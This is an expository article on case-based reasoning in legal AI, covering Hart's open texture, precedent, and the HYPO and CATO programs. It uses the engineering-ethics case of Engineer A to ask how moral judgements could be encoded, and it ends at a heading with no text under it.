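# Case-based reasoning from law and its use in encoding moral judgements in computers

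## Principles, facts and precedent: the background

Case-based reasoning is the practice of answering a new question by comparing it with questions that have already been answered. Lawyers in England, the United States and other common-law countries do it daily. Since the early 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers have written programs that do a version of it. These programs use stored decisions, whereas earlier programs deduced answers from rules. A case is a description of a situation together with the decision someone reached and, if recorded, the reason for it. A program's collection of cases is called its case base. Researchers applied the technique first to law and then to ethics, where people also argue by comparison but no court can give a final ruling. How much of the legal method works in ethics depends a good deal on how a program connects the particular events of a case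 to the general terms in which people state their principles.

### An engineer's promise

A dilemma from professional ethics shows why the tie is hard to make. It comes from *Duty to Report Safety Violations* (1989), an opinion by the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). A client hired an engineer, whom the board calls Engineer A, to investigate the structure of an occupied 60-year-old apartment building. The client planned to sell the building "as is", without repairing anything, and the contract made the engineer's report confidential. Engineer A tested the structure and found it sound. The client then confided to him that the electrical and mechanical systems violated the applicable codes. Engineer A was not an electrical or mechanical engineer, but he realised that the defects could injure the occupants and told the client so. He mentioned the conversation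 briefly in his report and told no public authority.

The society's code of ethics contained provisions on both sides. Engineers had to act as faithful agents of their clients and could not disclose confidential information about a client's business affairs without consent. They also had to hold public safety "paramount", and if a client overruled their professional judgement in circumstances that endangered the public, they had to notify the client and any other appropriate authority. Another section forbade engineers to reveal a client's information except where the law or the code itself authorised or required it. That exception is circular, and the board admitted that its earlier opinions had not settled which provisions of the code allowed an engineer to disclose such information. NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* still contains both the paramount duty and the exception.

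A person can accept the whole code and still not know what it requires here. The word "paramount" ranks safety above confidentiality, but the ranking helps only once somebody has classed these facts as a danger to the public, and most old buildings contain something that could hurt someone. It is also unclear whether the client had overruled Engineer A's "professional judgment", since wiring lay outside his profession and he had only passed on a warning.

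### Open texture

A standard example of this gap in legal philosophy comes from Hart (1958), who imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes automobiles, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs a core of settled meaning if people are to communicate with it, but that around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Deduction cannot settle those cases, because it would need a premise such as "roller skates are vehicles", which is the point in dispute, so someone has to decide them and take responsibility for the decision.

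Hart's name for this feature of rules was open texture. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he traced it to more than the vagueness of words. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and for that reason they have not fully settled what they want. A town that bans cars for the sake of quiet has not yet considered how much quiet to give up for the pleasure of a child with an electric toy car. When the child arrives, the town must choose, and the choice makes its aim more definite than it was. An open-textured concept, then, is a general term whose application to new facts no definition settles in advance. "Reasonable care" and "fair rate" are legal examples, and "public safety" in the engineers' code is another. (The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had used the phrase for the potential vagueness of words in extreme, hypothetical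 circumstances. Brian Bix, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991), argues that Hart was mainly defending a policy of leaving judges some discretion.)

Even the core may be less settled than Hart supposed. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller asked what should happen if a group of patriots wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) calls this counterexample gripping in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to keep out a monument. If Fuller was right, a list of vehicles would not be enough to decide even the cases that look easy, because they also depend on the rule's purpose.

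Hart's account of the penumbra bears directly on case-based reasoning, because applying a rule there becomes a comparison of cases. In the penumbra, he wrote, the language of a rule does little more than mark out an authoritative example, the plain case, and the person deciding must ask whether the new situation resembles it sufficiently in relevant respects. The comparison is itself uncertain, because an example doesn't show which of its features matter. Hart illustrated this with a father who bares his head on entering a church and tells his son to watch how one behaves. The boy has to work out whether he should also copy his father in using the right hand, moving slowly, or putting the hat under the seat.

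### What lawyers do with precedent

Common-law courts have faced that uncertainty for centuries and have methods for handling it. A precedent is a past decision that later decision-makers are expected to follow or distinguish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a typical judgment contains the facts, the legal issue, the court's reasoning, its ruling on the issue, and the result (who won).

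The encyclopedia's running example concerns a trustee, someone who holds property for another person's benefit, who wrongfully gives the property away. The recipient paid nothing for it, but she acted in good faith and did not know about the wrong. Suppose a court rules that she must give it back because she received trust property, the transfer was in breach of trust, and she did not pay. In a later dispute with the same three features, the court must follow this precedent unless it can distinguish the new case from it. If the new facts fall outside the ruling but resemble the old ones, the beneficiary's lawyer can still argue by analogy, though an analogy does not bind the court.

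To distinguish a precedent is to decline to follow it by pointing to a relevant difference. Suppose that a second recipient, before learning of the breach, used the property as security for a loan. A court may let her keep it. Written as conditions and conclusions, the two rulings are:

- first case: received trust property + breach of trust + did not pay → must restore it
- second case: received trust property + breach of trust + did not pay + relied on the receipt to her cost → may keep it

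When a court distinguishes an earlier case, its new ruling must retain every condition of the old one and be compatible with the old case's result. The second constraint is the more restrictive. A later court cannot excuse a recipient merely because she acted in good faith, since the recipient in the first case did so too and lost. Overruling is more drastic, because the court declares that the earlier decision was wrong and deprives it of binding force. Only some courts may overrule. The English Court of Appeal could not overrule the House of Lords, for many years the highest court, but it could distinguish the Lords' decisions.

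These moves depend on an agreed description of the precedent, which is not always easy to get. In one famous case, a person fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. A lawyer could describe the ginger beer as a beverage, a consumable or an article for human use. The wider the description, the more later cases the ruling covers, and lawyers have to read the whole judgment to find how wide a description the court's reasons support.

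The engineers' board argued in much the same way about Engineer A. It first considered Case 82-2, in which an engineer inspected a house for a prospective buyer and sent a copy of the report to the real estate firm handling the sale. NSPE pointed out that this client had given the engineer no confidential information, whereas Engineer A's client had confided in him, so the confidentiality section applied to Engineer A. The board then drew an analogy with Case 84-5, in which an engineer recommended a full-time representative on site because the construction work was potentially dangerous. When the client refused because of the cost, the engineer continued with the work. In the board's view, both engineers "went along" when they should have insisted. It concluded that safety took precedence and that Engineer A's silence was unethical.

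A related opinion, NSPE's *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety* (Case 90-5), shows how much can depend on which feature is used to distinguish two cases. Tenants were suing the owner of their building over other defects. An engineer working for the owner's attorney discovered serious structural faults that he believed were an immediate threat to the tenants, and the attorney told him to keep quiet. NSPE again held that silence was unethical and again set Case 82-2 aside, this time because the attorney and the owner had no conflicting interests. This distinction is weak because the engineer's duty was to warn the tenants, who were the owner's opponents in the lawsuit, just as the house-buyer in Case 82-2 was bargaining against the seller. The immediate danger explains the verdict much better than the lack of conflict between the owner and the attorney.

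### Rules in early legal programs

The first legal programs mostly worked with rules, which was natural because statutes already look like rules. *AI and Law*, a 2003 history of the field by Rissland, Ashley and Loui, describes several. L. Thorne McCarty's TAXMAN (1977) treated questions of corporate tax as theorems to prove. By 1981, Donald Waterman and Mark Peterson at the RAND Corporation had built a program for settling product liability claims. It was an expert system, which means it applied rules obtained from specialists. At Imperial College London, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and their colleagues wrote part of the British Nationality Act as a logic program.

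Such a program typically reasons backwards from a conclusion. To establish that Engineer A had to report the defects, it would look for a rule with that conclusion and try to prove each of the rule's conditions, using further rules where it had them. Eventually it would reach a condition, such as "public safety is endangered", that no rule covered. It would then have to ask the user, who wanted help with that question. Adding another rule doesn't solve the problem, because the new rule will also contain general terms. The Imperial College group reported trouble with open-textured terms, and also with negation, exceptions and counterfactual conditions. Waterman and Peterson had met similar problems.

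Anne Gardner addressed this difficulty in her 1984 Stanford dissertation. Her program analysed examination questions about offer and acceptance in contract law, and she asked what it should do "when the rules run out". She had it turn to examples, which were general, prototypical patterns of fact rather than actual precedents. Rules remained useful elsewhere. By the mid-1990s government agencies in the Netherlands and Australia were running rule-based systems, and Rissland and colleagues also credit the Imperial College project with showing how a logical model can expose conflicts and ambiguities in a statute during drafting.

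### From mathematical examples to legal hypotheticals

Edwina Rissland, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, came to case-based reasoning from mathematics. Her doctoral research, completed in 1977, modelled mathematical understanding as a network in which concrete examples were prominent. She next studied how people produce examples that meet given requirements. Her method, constrained example generation, retrieves a known example that meets as many of the requirements as possible and modifies it to meet the rest. Suppose someone wants a continuous function that is never negative and has a sharp corner at 2. The function |x| meets the first two requirements but has its corner at 0. Changing it to |x − 2| moves the corner to 2. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, call this procedure a forerunner of case-based systems that adapt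 old solutions to new problems.

Law teachers invent hypotheticals to test a doctrine. *Examples In The Legal Domain* (Rissland, 1982) works through a set of them about which promises a court should enforce. Aunt Tillie promises her nephew Charlie $10,000 because he is such a nice boy. Under the doctrine of consideration, which asks whether the promisee gave something in return, this is a gift and the promise is unenforceable. If Charlie offers his third-grade painting in exchange, or offers to mow the lawn, the promise begins to look like a bargain. If his surname is Picasso, the painting looks more valuable, but courts applying the doctrine are not supposed to consider whether what the promisee gave was adequate. If Charlie has relied on the promise and put down a non-refundable deposit on a car, the doctrine of reliance favours him, although consideration still does not.

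Each variation changes one fact to test whether that fact affects the answer. This method suits a computer if the facts are stored in labelled slots. Rissland gave the promise cases five slots: the person promising, the promise, the person receiving it, any action in return, and the relation between the two people. A program could then create a new hypothetical by changing what filled a slot. The first experiments used simple requests, such as "more general" or "more specific", and could not yet handle a request for a more surprising case. By 1984 she and her student Kevin Ashley were modifying cases to make them stronger or weaker for one of the parties (Rissland et al., 1984, *Explaining and Arguing with Examples*). The work led to HYPO, the first legal program to argue from actual precedents.

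### Casuistry

Moral philosophy has a case-based tradition, casuistry, that is much older than any of these programs. Casuists reason about a new case by comparing it with cases whose verdict people already agree on. Casuistry flourished among Catholic moral theologians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but its name became a term of abuse after Blaise Pascal attacked the laxity of Jesuit casuists in the 1650s. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out to rehabilitate it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with an American national commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s and noticed that its members could often agree about particular kinds of experiment while disagreeing about the principles that justified their agreement.

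A casuist in their sense starts from paradigm cases, in which a moral maxim such as "keep your promises" plainly holds, and then considers cases where the circumstances make the maxim less certain or another maxim conflicts with it. The engineering opinions can be ordered this way. In Case 82-2 the house was in generally good condition, disclosure protected nobody, and the engineer should have respected his client's confidence. In Case 90-5 the engineer had himself found faults that threatened the tenants' lives, and he had to disclose them. Engineer A's situation lies between these two, since the danger was real but he knew of it only from the client and could not judge it as an expert. A casuist would ask which of the two clear cases it is closer to, and in which respects.

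Casuistry closely resembles legal argument, but a paradigm case and a precedent have different kinds of authority. A precedent can bind a later court even if that court thinks it mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that individuals do not normally treat their own past decisions this way and feel free to reconsider them. A casuist's paradigm guides later judgement because people think its verdict is correct, and it stops doing so if they change their minds, which is one reason critics worry about who chooses the paradigms.

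### What a program has to store

To use a past moral judgement in any of these ways, a program needs the facts, the features of the facts that matter, the verdict and the reason for it. A simplified record of the three opinions in the argument about Engineer A might look like this.

| | Case 82-2 | Case 84-5 | Case 89-7 (Engineer A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | An engineer inspects a house for a buyer and sends a copy of the report to the real estate firm | An engineer recommends a site representative, the client refuses to pay for one, and the engineer carries on | A client confides that wiring and machinery violate codes, and the engineer tells no authority |
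| Features that matter | No consent to disclosure; no serious defect | Danger during construction; client rejects the advice; engineer goes along | Danger to occupants; promise of confidentiality; client will not repair; engineer goes along |
| Verdict | Disclosure was unethical | Carrying on was unethical | Silence was unethical |
| Reason | The client's right to confidentiality | Public safety comes before the client's costs | Public safety comes before confidentiality |

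Verdicts alone would be of little use because a program could not tell which new cases they apply to. If it had facts and verdicts but no marked features, it would, like the boy in church, have no way of knowing whether the building's age matters as much as its wiring. The reason for the verdict is what connects Case 84-5 with Engineer A, since a missing site representative and a faulty electrical system have little in common on the surface.

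The second row is also the hardest to fill in. The board published its opinions as prose, so somebody has to read them and decide that "client rejects the advice" is a feature worth recording and that it covers both a refusal to hire a representative and a refusal to repair a building. Getting expert knowledge into a form that a program can use is called knowledge engineering. People make much of the moral judgement at this stage, before the program compares any cases.

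## Dimensions: how HYPO ties facts to a legal claim

HYPO dealt mainly with American lawsuits claiming that a competitor had misappropriated a trade secret. A firm that keeps valuable information confidential can sue a rival who obtains it improperly, but lawyers do not agree on exactly what the firm must prove. *Modelling Legal Argument* (Ashley, 1988), the dissertation that describes HYPO in full, cites one commentary that lists three elements (novelty, secrecy and business value) and two treatises whose authors decline to list any. Secrecy is itself open-textured, because a firm can hardly develop and sell a product without disclosing something about it, and the statutes are too general to settle how much disclosure is too much.

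HYPO could compare disputes on thirteen scales, which its designers called dimensions, but it contained no definition of a secret.

### The parts of a dimension

In Ashley's definition, a dimension identifies a feature that at least two cases on the same legal claim share and that lets a program compare how strong the plaintiffs' positions are. It has three main parts. The prerequisites are facts that must be present for the comparison to make sense. The focal slot holds the fact that varies. The range gives the values this fact can take and shows which direction helps the plaintiff and which helps the defendant.

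The dimension Secrets-Disclosed-Outsiders concerns how many outsiders the plaintiff has told its secrets. It applies if two corporations compete, the plaintiff makes a product and has information about it, and there is some record of disclosures. Its focal slot is the number of outsiders, which ranges from 0 to 10,000,000, and a smaller number is better for the plaintiff. The table also lists two other dimensions, and all three require two competing firms.

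| | Secrets disclosed to outsiders | Security measures | Competitive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial prerequisite | The plaintiff disclosed product information | There is information about the plaintiff's precautions | The defendant saved time or money in development |
| What varies | Number of outsiders told | Which precautions the plaintiff took | Development time and cost saved |
| What helps the plaintiff | Fewer outsiders | More precautions | Larger savings |

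HYPO compared precautions as sets rather than numbers, so a firm that had taken all of another firm's precautions and more had the stronger position. In one stored case, the plaintiff, USM, controlled access to its premises, restricted visitors and had its employees sign nondisclosure agreements. Healy, the plaintiff in another case, took only minimal measures, so HYPO ranked USM's position higher. If two firms had each taken a precaution that the other had not, this test would rank neither higher.

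A dimension turns an event into evidence. Suppose a manufacturer shows a customer the inside of its new machine. A lawyer records the demonstration as a disclosure to one outsider. This satisfies the last prerequisite of Secrets-Disclosed-Outsiders, so the dimension applies. The count of one places the dispute near the pro-plaintiff end of the range, and the program can compare it with decided cases in which plaintiffs told 100 or 6,000 people. The program never concludes that the information is or is not secret. Ashley insists that dimensions are only features that make a claim stronger or weaker, not necessary or sufficient conditions for winning it.

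The designers based these features on court decisions rather than on their own authority. For each dimension, at least one court had reached its decision because of the feature or despite it, and a lawyer could cite that case to defend the feature's relevance.

### Entering a dispute

In *Compare and Contrast*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) applied HYPO to a dispute with facts from a 1971 lawsuit, *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*. Crown developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers between 1962 and 1964. Kawneer developed a competing one between 1962 and 1968, and Crown alleged that it had done so by misappropriating trade secrets. Crown had by then sold power packs to five public retail establishments, which had them installed. It had also disclosed information about the pack to a third party, and one of its employees had disclosed information to Kawneer in 1963 and 1965. The pack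 had no unique features that were not already generally known.

A lawyer using HYPO entered facts like these through menus, which filled in linked forms for the parties, their products, the product information, any disclosures and so on. The program then identified which of its factual predicates the dispute satisfied. Factual predicates are short general statements, such as "disclosures exist". Each dimension's prerequisites are made up of these predicates, and HYPO checked the dimensions one at a time to find those that applied.

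For Crown it found only one, the number of outsiders told. Three more were near misses, which means that the crucial prerequisite was missing but the others were present:

- Restricted disclosure requires that some of the outsiders agreed to keep the information confidential, and none of Crown's had.
- Competitive advantage requires that the defendant saved time or money. Kawneer had taken six years over its power pack and Crown about two.
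- Vertical knowledge concerns information about a customer's business operations, which gives a plaintiff a weaker claim than technical information does.

Ashley considered a looser definition, which would count a dimension as a near miss whenever any one prerequisite was missing. He rejected it for this purpose because some prerequisites matter more than others. If the defendant makes no competing product, the dispute is of a different kind, even though only one prerequisite is missing. But if the firms compete and nobody has mentioned disclosures, a lawyer ought to ask about them.

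HYPO's analysis also depended on what the lawyer took the facts to be. Ashley and Rissland count five outsiders, evidently the five retail establishments. (Their sample of the program's argument has seven, perhaps because it adds the third party and Kawneer.) But a shopkeeper who buys an automatic door does not learn from the purchase how its power pack works, so counting the sale as a disclosure is already a legal judgement. The real court had to make that judgement, and it held that the sale was a public disclosure even if an engineer would have had to disable the pack and examine it to discover the secrets. HYPO received the judgement as part of its input, so the most contestable step from event to legal category in the Crown dispute took place before the program ran.

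### Ordering the precedents

HYPO next retrieved the cases that shared dimensions with the dispute, counting dimensions that nearly applied as well as those that fully applied. It arranged them in a claim lattice, a branching diagram with the current dispute and all its dimensions at the top. Each lower node held the cases that shared a particular subset of those dimensions. Cases that shared more dimensions were nearer the top.

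Lawyers call a precedent "on point" when it closely matches the dispute in hand, and the lattice gives this idea an exact meaning. Write D(x) for the set of dimensions in case x, and f for the current dispute. Case a is more on point than case b if it shares with f everything that b shares and something else as well:

D(b) ∩ D(f) ⊊ D(a) ∩ D(f)

If a dispute involves disclosures, security measures and a nondisclosure agreement, a precedent with disclosures and security measures is more on point than one with disclosures alone. A precedent that shares only the nondisclosure agreement cannot be ranked against either of these. It is on another branch of the lattice, and Ashley and Rissland treat each major branch as a different way to argue the case. HYPO compares precedents without numerical weights, so it does not need a measure of how much a nondisclosure agreement counts relative to security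 measures.

The most on-point cases are those closest to the top that do not depend on a near miss. Crown's lattice contained two useful ones, *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam* and *Midland-Ross v. Yokana*. In both, the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and lost. (The Crown case was itself in the case base, and HYPO classed it as on point to itself.) None of the most on-point cases favoured Crown. *Data General v. Digital Computer Controls*, which the plaintiff had won, was nearer the top because it involved both disclosures and restricted disclosures. Since restricted disclosures were only a near miss for Crown, HYPO classed *Data General* as potentially most on point.

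| Case | Outsiders told | Did they agree to confidentiality? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crown | 5 | No | Defendant |
| Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam | 100 | No | Defendant |
| Data General | 6,000 | Yes | Plaintiff |

Fewer disclosures are supposed to help the plaintiff, yet the only plaintiff to win among these three had told by far the most people. No cut-off on the number of outsiders could reproduce these results, because the number is informative only when other things are equal, and in Data General the outsiders had promised to keep quiet. A program that had learned a cut-off from Midland-Ross, say "more than 100 outsiders means no secret", would have decided Data General wrongly. HYPO kept the whole case, so it could show the lawyer both the disclosures and the promises.

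### Point, response and rebuttal

HYPO used the lattice to produce a three-step argument, which its designers called a 3-ply argument. One side makes a point by citing a precedent, the other side responds, and the first side may answer the response. The argument about Crown, with Kawneer going first, ran as follows.

1. Kawneer should win because, in Midland-Ross and Yokana, plaintiffs who had disclosed their secrets to outsiders lost.
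2. Crown replies that the plaintiff in Midland-Ross told 100 outsiders and Crown told only a handful. Besides, the plaintiff in Data General told 6,000 and still won.
3. Kawneer answers that in Data General the outsiders had agreed to keep the information secret. Crown's outsiders had made no such agreement.

Crown's reply distinguishes Midland-Ross by comparing it with the current dispute along a dimension they share, while Kawneer's answer distinguishes Data General by pointing to a dimension that is not common to both disputes. HYPO could also respond by citing an opposing case more on point than the one the other side had used. Crown had no such case, which is the main reason its position was weak.

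HYPO also needed a way to determine which cases a party could sensibly open with. Crown and Data General both involved disclosures, and the plaintiff in Data General won, but it would be absurd for Crown to argue that it should win because it too had disclosed its secrets. The designers therefore classed nine of the dimensions as strengths for the plaintiff and the other four as weaknesses. A plaintiff could open with a favourable precedent only if the two disputes shared a strength. Crown could cite Data General only in reply, as a counterexample to the idea that a plaintiff who discloses its secrets must lose.

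The real court in Crown also cited Midland-Ross, and Ashley and Rissland present this agreement as support for their method. It is some support, but HYPO was choosing from a small case base that they had assembled themselves. The court also reasoned differently from HYPO. It said that selling the power packs was a public disclosure that defeated the claim, and in that passage it gave no weight to how many Crown had sold. If the court was right, Crown's reply comparing 5 outsiders with 100 is weak. HYPO produced that reply because the focal slot recorded only the number of people told, although the dimension was also meant to capture the kind of disclosure.

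### Arguments for both sides

HYPO assessed how strong each side's argument was, using criteria that Ashley lists, but gave no verdict. A point survives if the opponent cannot cite a contrary case that is more on point. If all the surviving points belong to one side, that side has the stronger argument. By this standard, Kawneer's argument was much stronger. But Ashley says the criteria are too weak to determine who wins a case, and he doubts any criteria could.

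Often both sides had surviving points. In the dissertation's running example, an invented dispute, an employee had developed a product alone for a company called Amexxco and had signed a nondisclosure agreement. HYPO reported that both sides could make a strong argument. Amexxco could cite *Structural Dynamics*, in which a similar agreement prevailed even though the employee was the sole developer. The defendant could reply that, unlike in Amexxco's dispute, the employee had received something of value for signing, the agreement had mentioned the product specifically, and a former employee had brought development information to that case's defendant. The defendant could also cite *Amoco v. Lindley*, in which the sole developer won despite an agreement. HYPO found no response to this for Amexxco, but it didn't conclude that Amexxco would lose.

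For a lawyer preparing a case this is useful, since she needs to know the best arguments against her client as well as for him. A judge needs something more. So does Engineer A, who must either report the wiring or keep quiet. A program like HYPO could set out for him the strongest precedents for disclosure and for confidentiality, and he would still have to choose. (Predicting outcomes became a separate line of work, and it is among the topics of the later papers that Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, introduces.)

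### Moving a case along a dimension

HYPO's name comes from its hypotheticals. Rissland and Ashley (1986), in *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device*, modelled them partly on oral argument before the US Supreme Court, where the Justices interrupt lawyers to pose changed versions of the facts. In the Sony case of 1984, film studios argued that Sony was liable if it sold video recorders knowing that customers would copy copyrighted programmes. A Justice asked whether this would hold if the owners of ten percent of all programmes did not mind copying. The studios' lawyer thought ten percent too small to matter. When asked about fifty percent, he said that Sony would be liable even if only a single programme were under copyright. The Justice then asked whether Xerox was liable for illegal photocopies, and the lawyer had to agree to be consistent. The Justice called this "a rather extreme position".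 Sony won because the recorder had substantial lawful uses.

The Justice had varied one quantity, the share of programmes that people could freely copy, until the studios' rule looked unattractive. HYPO could vary cases in this way because each dimension already contained a quantity, its limits and a direction. Rissland and Ashley illustrate five methods with an invented dispute in which Cupcake gained access to Widget-King's confidential product information and saved money on a competing product.

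HYPO could start with a near miss and add the missing fact. Widget-King had told nobody its secret, so the program added five disclosures. It could then weaken Widget-King's case by raising the number to 150, more than the 100 at which the plaintiff in Midland-Ross lost. It could also add a conflicting dimension. For example, it could have all 150 people sign nondisclosure agreements, which made Data General relevant. Finally, HYPO could take the number of disclosures to an extreme. Widget-King's case was strongest with none and weakest with either 6,000, the highest number in any stored case, or 10,000,000, the highest the program allowed.

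The fifth method changed the facts of a dispute to make it more like a decided case that had gone the other way. *Telex v. IBM* was a strong case for IBM, whose former employee had taken development notes to Telex. HYPO could change IBM's technical information into information about a customer's business operations. The defendant in *Automated Systems v. Service Bureau* had won because the information was of this kind, so that case became relevant and gave Telex a new argument.

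HYPO chose new values by reference to stored cases when suitable ones were available, and otherwise changed values arbitrarily. An arbitrary increase from 5 outsiders to 20 would have weakened Widget-King's position, but nobody could say which precedents the change made relevant. An increase to 150 put the dispute past a known losing case.

Like the variations on Aunt Tillie's promise, these hypotheticals test the boundary of a concept one fact at a time. In HYPO, a change in which side had the best precedents showed that a fact mattered. Ashley and Rissland tested Crown this way by keeping the number of outsiders the same and adding only that the outsiders had agreed to confidentiality. Restricted disclosure, previously a near miss, now applied, and Data General became more on point than either of Kawneer's cases. When HYPO ran the argument again, Crown could answer Kawneer's opening point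 by citing Data General and noting that nobody in Midland-Ross or Yokana had promised confidentiality. The plaintiff, rather than the defendant, now had the stronger argument. On these precedents, whether information remains secret depends more on what the outsiders promised than on how many there were.

But if enough people are told a secret, the number must matter. Rissland and Ashley admit that HYPO lacked the knowledge that a secret told to ten million people is no longer a secret, even if all of them have promised to keep it. HYPO had only the information that the two dimensions conflicted and that an extreme value on one might make the conflict moot, so it could construct the test case, but a person had to recognise the answer. Similarly, the Xerox hypothetical in the Sony exchange worked only because the people in the courtroom already thought that holding Xerox liable would go too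 far.

HYPO produced one of its better hypotheticals by accident. An earlier version of the program started with a dispute in which the plaintiff had a very strong position. The plaintiff's knowledge of computer hardware was novel, employees could not learn it at a competitor, and it had given the plaintiff a year's lead. The program changed this into knowledge of bank accounting practices, which should have put the plaintiff in difficulty under the precedent of Automated Systems. The lawyer using the program saw at once that the precedent could be distinguished, since nothing in it suggested knowledge so novel or valuable, and that one might argue for protecting business knowledge of this quality. Rissland and Ashley then added methods for making such cases deliberately. Researchers now use language models to write variations of moral cases with a similar aim.

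### What people had to supply

Ashley chose HYPO's dimensions by hand, mainly from legal treatises and law review articles, whose footnotes often group cases that share an important feature and note how they differ. For each dimension, somebody had to write the prerequisites, choose the quantity, set its range and decide which direction favoured the plaintiff. The thirty cases in the 1988 case base, some of them hypothetical, were also entered by hand. A user with a new dispute had to describe it in the program's forms, and a fact with no slot could not affect the result.

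The person entering a case into HYPO recorded the facts that the court had reported, the claims and the winner, but did not have to extract the court's rationale, which is often the hardest part of an opinion to state. HYPO treated whatever favoured the winner as having outweighed whatever favoured the loser. As a result, the program could not distinguish cases in which the court had relied on all of the winner's strengths from cases in which it had relied on just one.

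Legal theorists had long complained that accounts of analogy leave out the main step, which is deciding which similarities matter. Ashley claims that HYPO fills this gap. In HYPO, a similarity matters if some court has decided a case because of it or in spite of it, and the closest cases show which similarities matter most in a given dispute. An alternative is to appeal to general principles, as Ronald Dworkin does in his theory of law and John Rawls does in his theory of justice. Ashley objects that the party who stands to lose under a principle will dispute what it means and whether it applies. The other party will then cite cases to show that it does apply, and the two will be arguing about similarities again. He concedes that HYPO's way of stopping this regress may not seem very satisfying philosophically, but he thinks a justification has to start somewhere.

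HYPO can start with what courts have decided, because courts have authority over the parties. A moral program that copied HYPO would have to start with somebody else's decisions, perhaps those of an ethics board. The board's opinions would show that it had treated a feature as relevant, but not that the feature is relevant.

The scales would be harder to build. A dimension for danger to the public might apply once an engineer has learned of a defect, vary with the likely harm, and favour disclosure more strongly as the harm increases. Case 90-5, where tenants faced an immediate threat, would lie near one end, and Case 82-2, where the house was sound, near the other. It is less clear where Engineer A's faulty wiring belongs. Outsiders can be counted, but harm combines how likely an injury is, how bad it would be and how many people it might affect, so two members of the board could reasonably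 put the same building in different places. One way to avoid this difficulty is to record only whether a feature is present in a case, as HYPO's successor CATO did. Its designers called these features factors.

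## Factors and the layers between facts and legal categories

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989, where he and his doctoral student Vincent Aleven built CATO, a program for teaching law students to argue with cases. CATO covered trade secret law, as HYPO had, but its 148 cases were much simpler records, each consisting of a result and a list of factors from a set of 26. A factor is a feature that a case either has or lacks, and its polarity is the side it always favours when present. "Security measures" has pro-plaintiff polarity, and "secrets disclosed to outsiders" has pro-defendant polarity.

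HYPO's users entered facts, and the program worked out which dimensions applied. In CATO, a person read the facts and decided which factors were present, so the program never received the facts. Aleven and Ashley could accept this because they were teaching students which differences between two cases matter, a step that comes after identifying the factors. To learn this, students needed a layer of legal reasons above the factors.

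### The factor hierarchy

CATO's factor hierarchy connects factors to more general conclusions, called abstract factors, and those to five legal issues. A link means that the lower item is a reason for or against the higher one. For example, "information is a trade secret" has three items directly below it. The plaintiff's efforts to maintain secrecy and the value of the information count for it, and the information being known or available elsewhere counts against it. These links are not classifications, since the value of information is not a kind of trade secret.

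Reasons that fall under the same abstract factor can conflict. If the defendant agreed not to disclose the information but the plaintiff later waived confidentiality, the waiver cancels the agreement. Other conflicts have no general answer. For example, a defendant may have deceived the plaintiff but also worked out the secret by taking the product apart. Whether the defendant used questionable means may depend on details that no factor covers.

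An invented pair of disputes shows what the hierarchy adds. The plaintiff won the precedent and cites it in the new dispute.

| Factor | Favours | Precedent | New dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the secret in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| Defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to change employers | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
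| Defendant agreed not to disclose | Plaintiff | Yes | No |

The disputes differ in three factors, but the defendant can use only two of them. A difference helps to distinguish a plaintiff's precedent only if it leaves the new plaintiff worse off. Write Pla(x) and Def(x) for the factors in case x that favour the plaintiff and the defendant, c for the precedent and n for the new dispute. The usable differences are then

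(Pla(c) − Pla(n)) ∪ (Def(n) − Def(c))

In this example they are the deception and the agreement. The payment to the employee is also a difference, but it strengthens the new plaintiff's position.

The defendant first points out that the new dispute, unlike the earlier one, involves no deception. The plaintiff can play this difference down by arguing that deception and paying off an employee both support the abstract factor "questionable means", so the defendant behaved improperly in both disputes, in different ways. The missing agreement gives the defendant a stronger argument, because nothing else in the new dispute indicates an express promise of confidentiality. The defendant can therefore play this difference up and say that only the earlier plaintiff had a promise to rely on.

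If the new defendant had known that the information was confidential, the plaintiff could have answered by arguing at a higher level that both disputes involved a confidential relationship, with or without a written promise. The choice of level therefore affects who has the better argument. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997) describes how CATO chose an interpretation of a difference to suit the comparison being made and blocked interpretations that other factors strongly contradicted.

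The engineering opinions need a layer of this kind. A list of concrete features would show no overlap between the refusal to pay for a site representative in Case 84-5 and the refusal of repairs in Engineer A's case. If both were linked to an abstract factor such as "client rejects safety advice", a program could match them, and a critic could see which link to dispute.

### Teaching with CATO

Aleven's hypothesis, stated in *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, was that a program with a model of case-based argument could teach students to argue this way by generating examples on request. In the first test, reported in *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, Aleven and Ashley (1995) compared traditional classroom teaching with CATO lessons led by a human tutor, using 17 beginning law students. The CATO lessons were as good as the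 classroom teaching but no better. With so few students, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction, and the tutor may have contributed as much as the program.

A later controlled experiment was more favourable. According to Rissland and colleagues, CATO taught the basic skills of case-based argument as effectively as an accomplished human instructor. But *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills* reports that CATO prepared students less well for the more demanding task of writing a legal memo. A memo-writer has to extract the relevant features from the facts and arrange many arguments into one, and CATO had spared its students much of the extraction.

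### What a dimension loses when it becomes a factor

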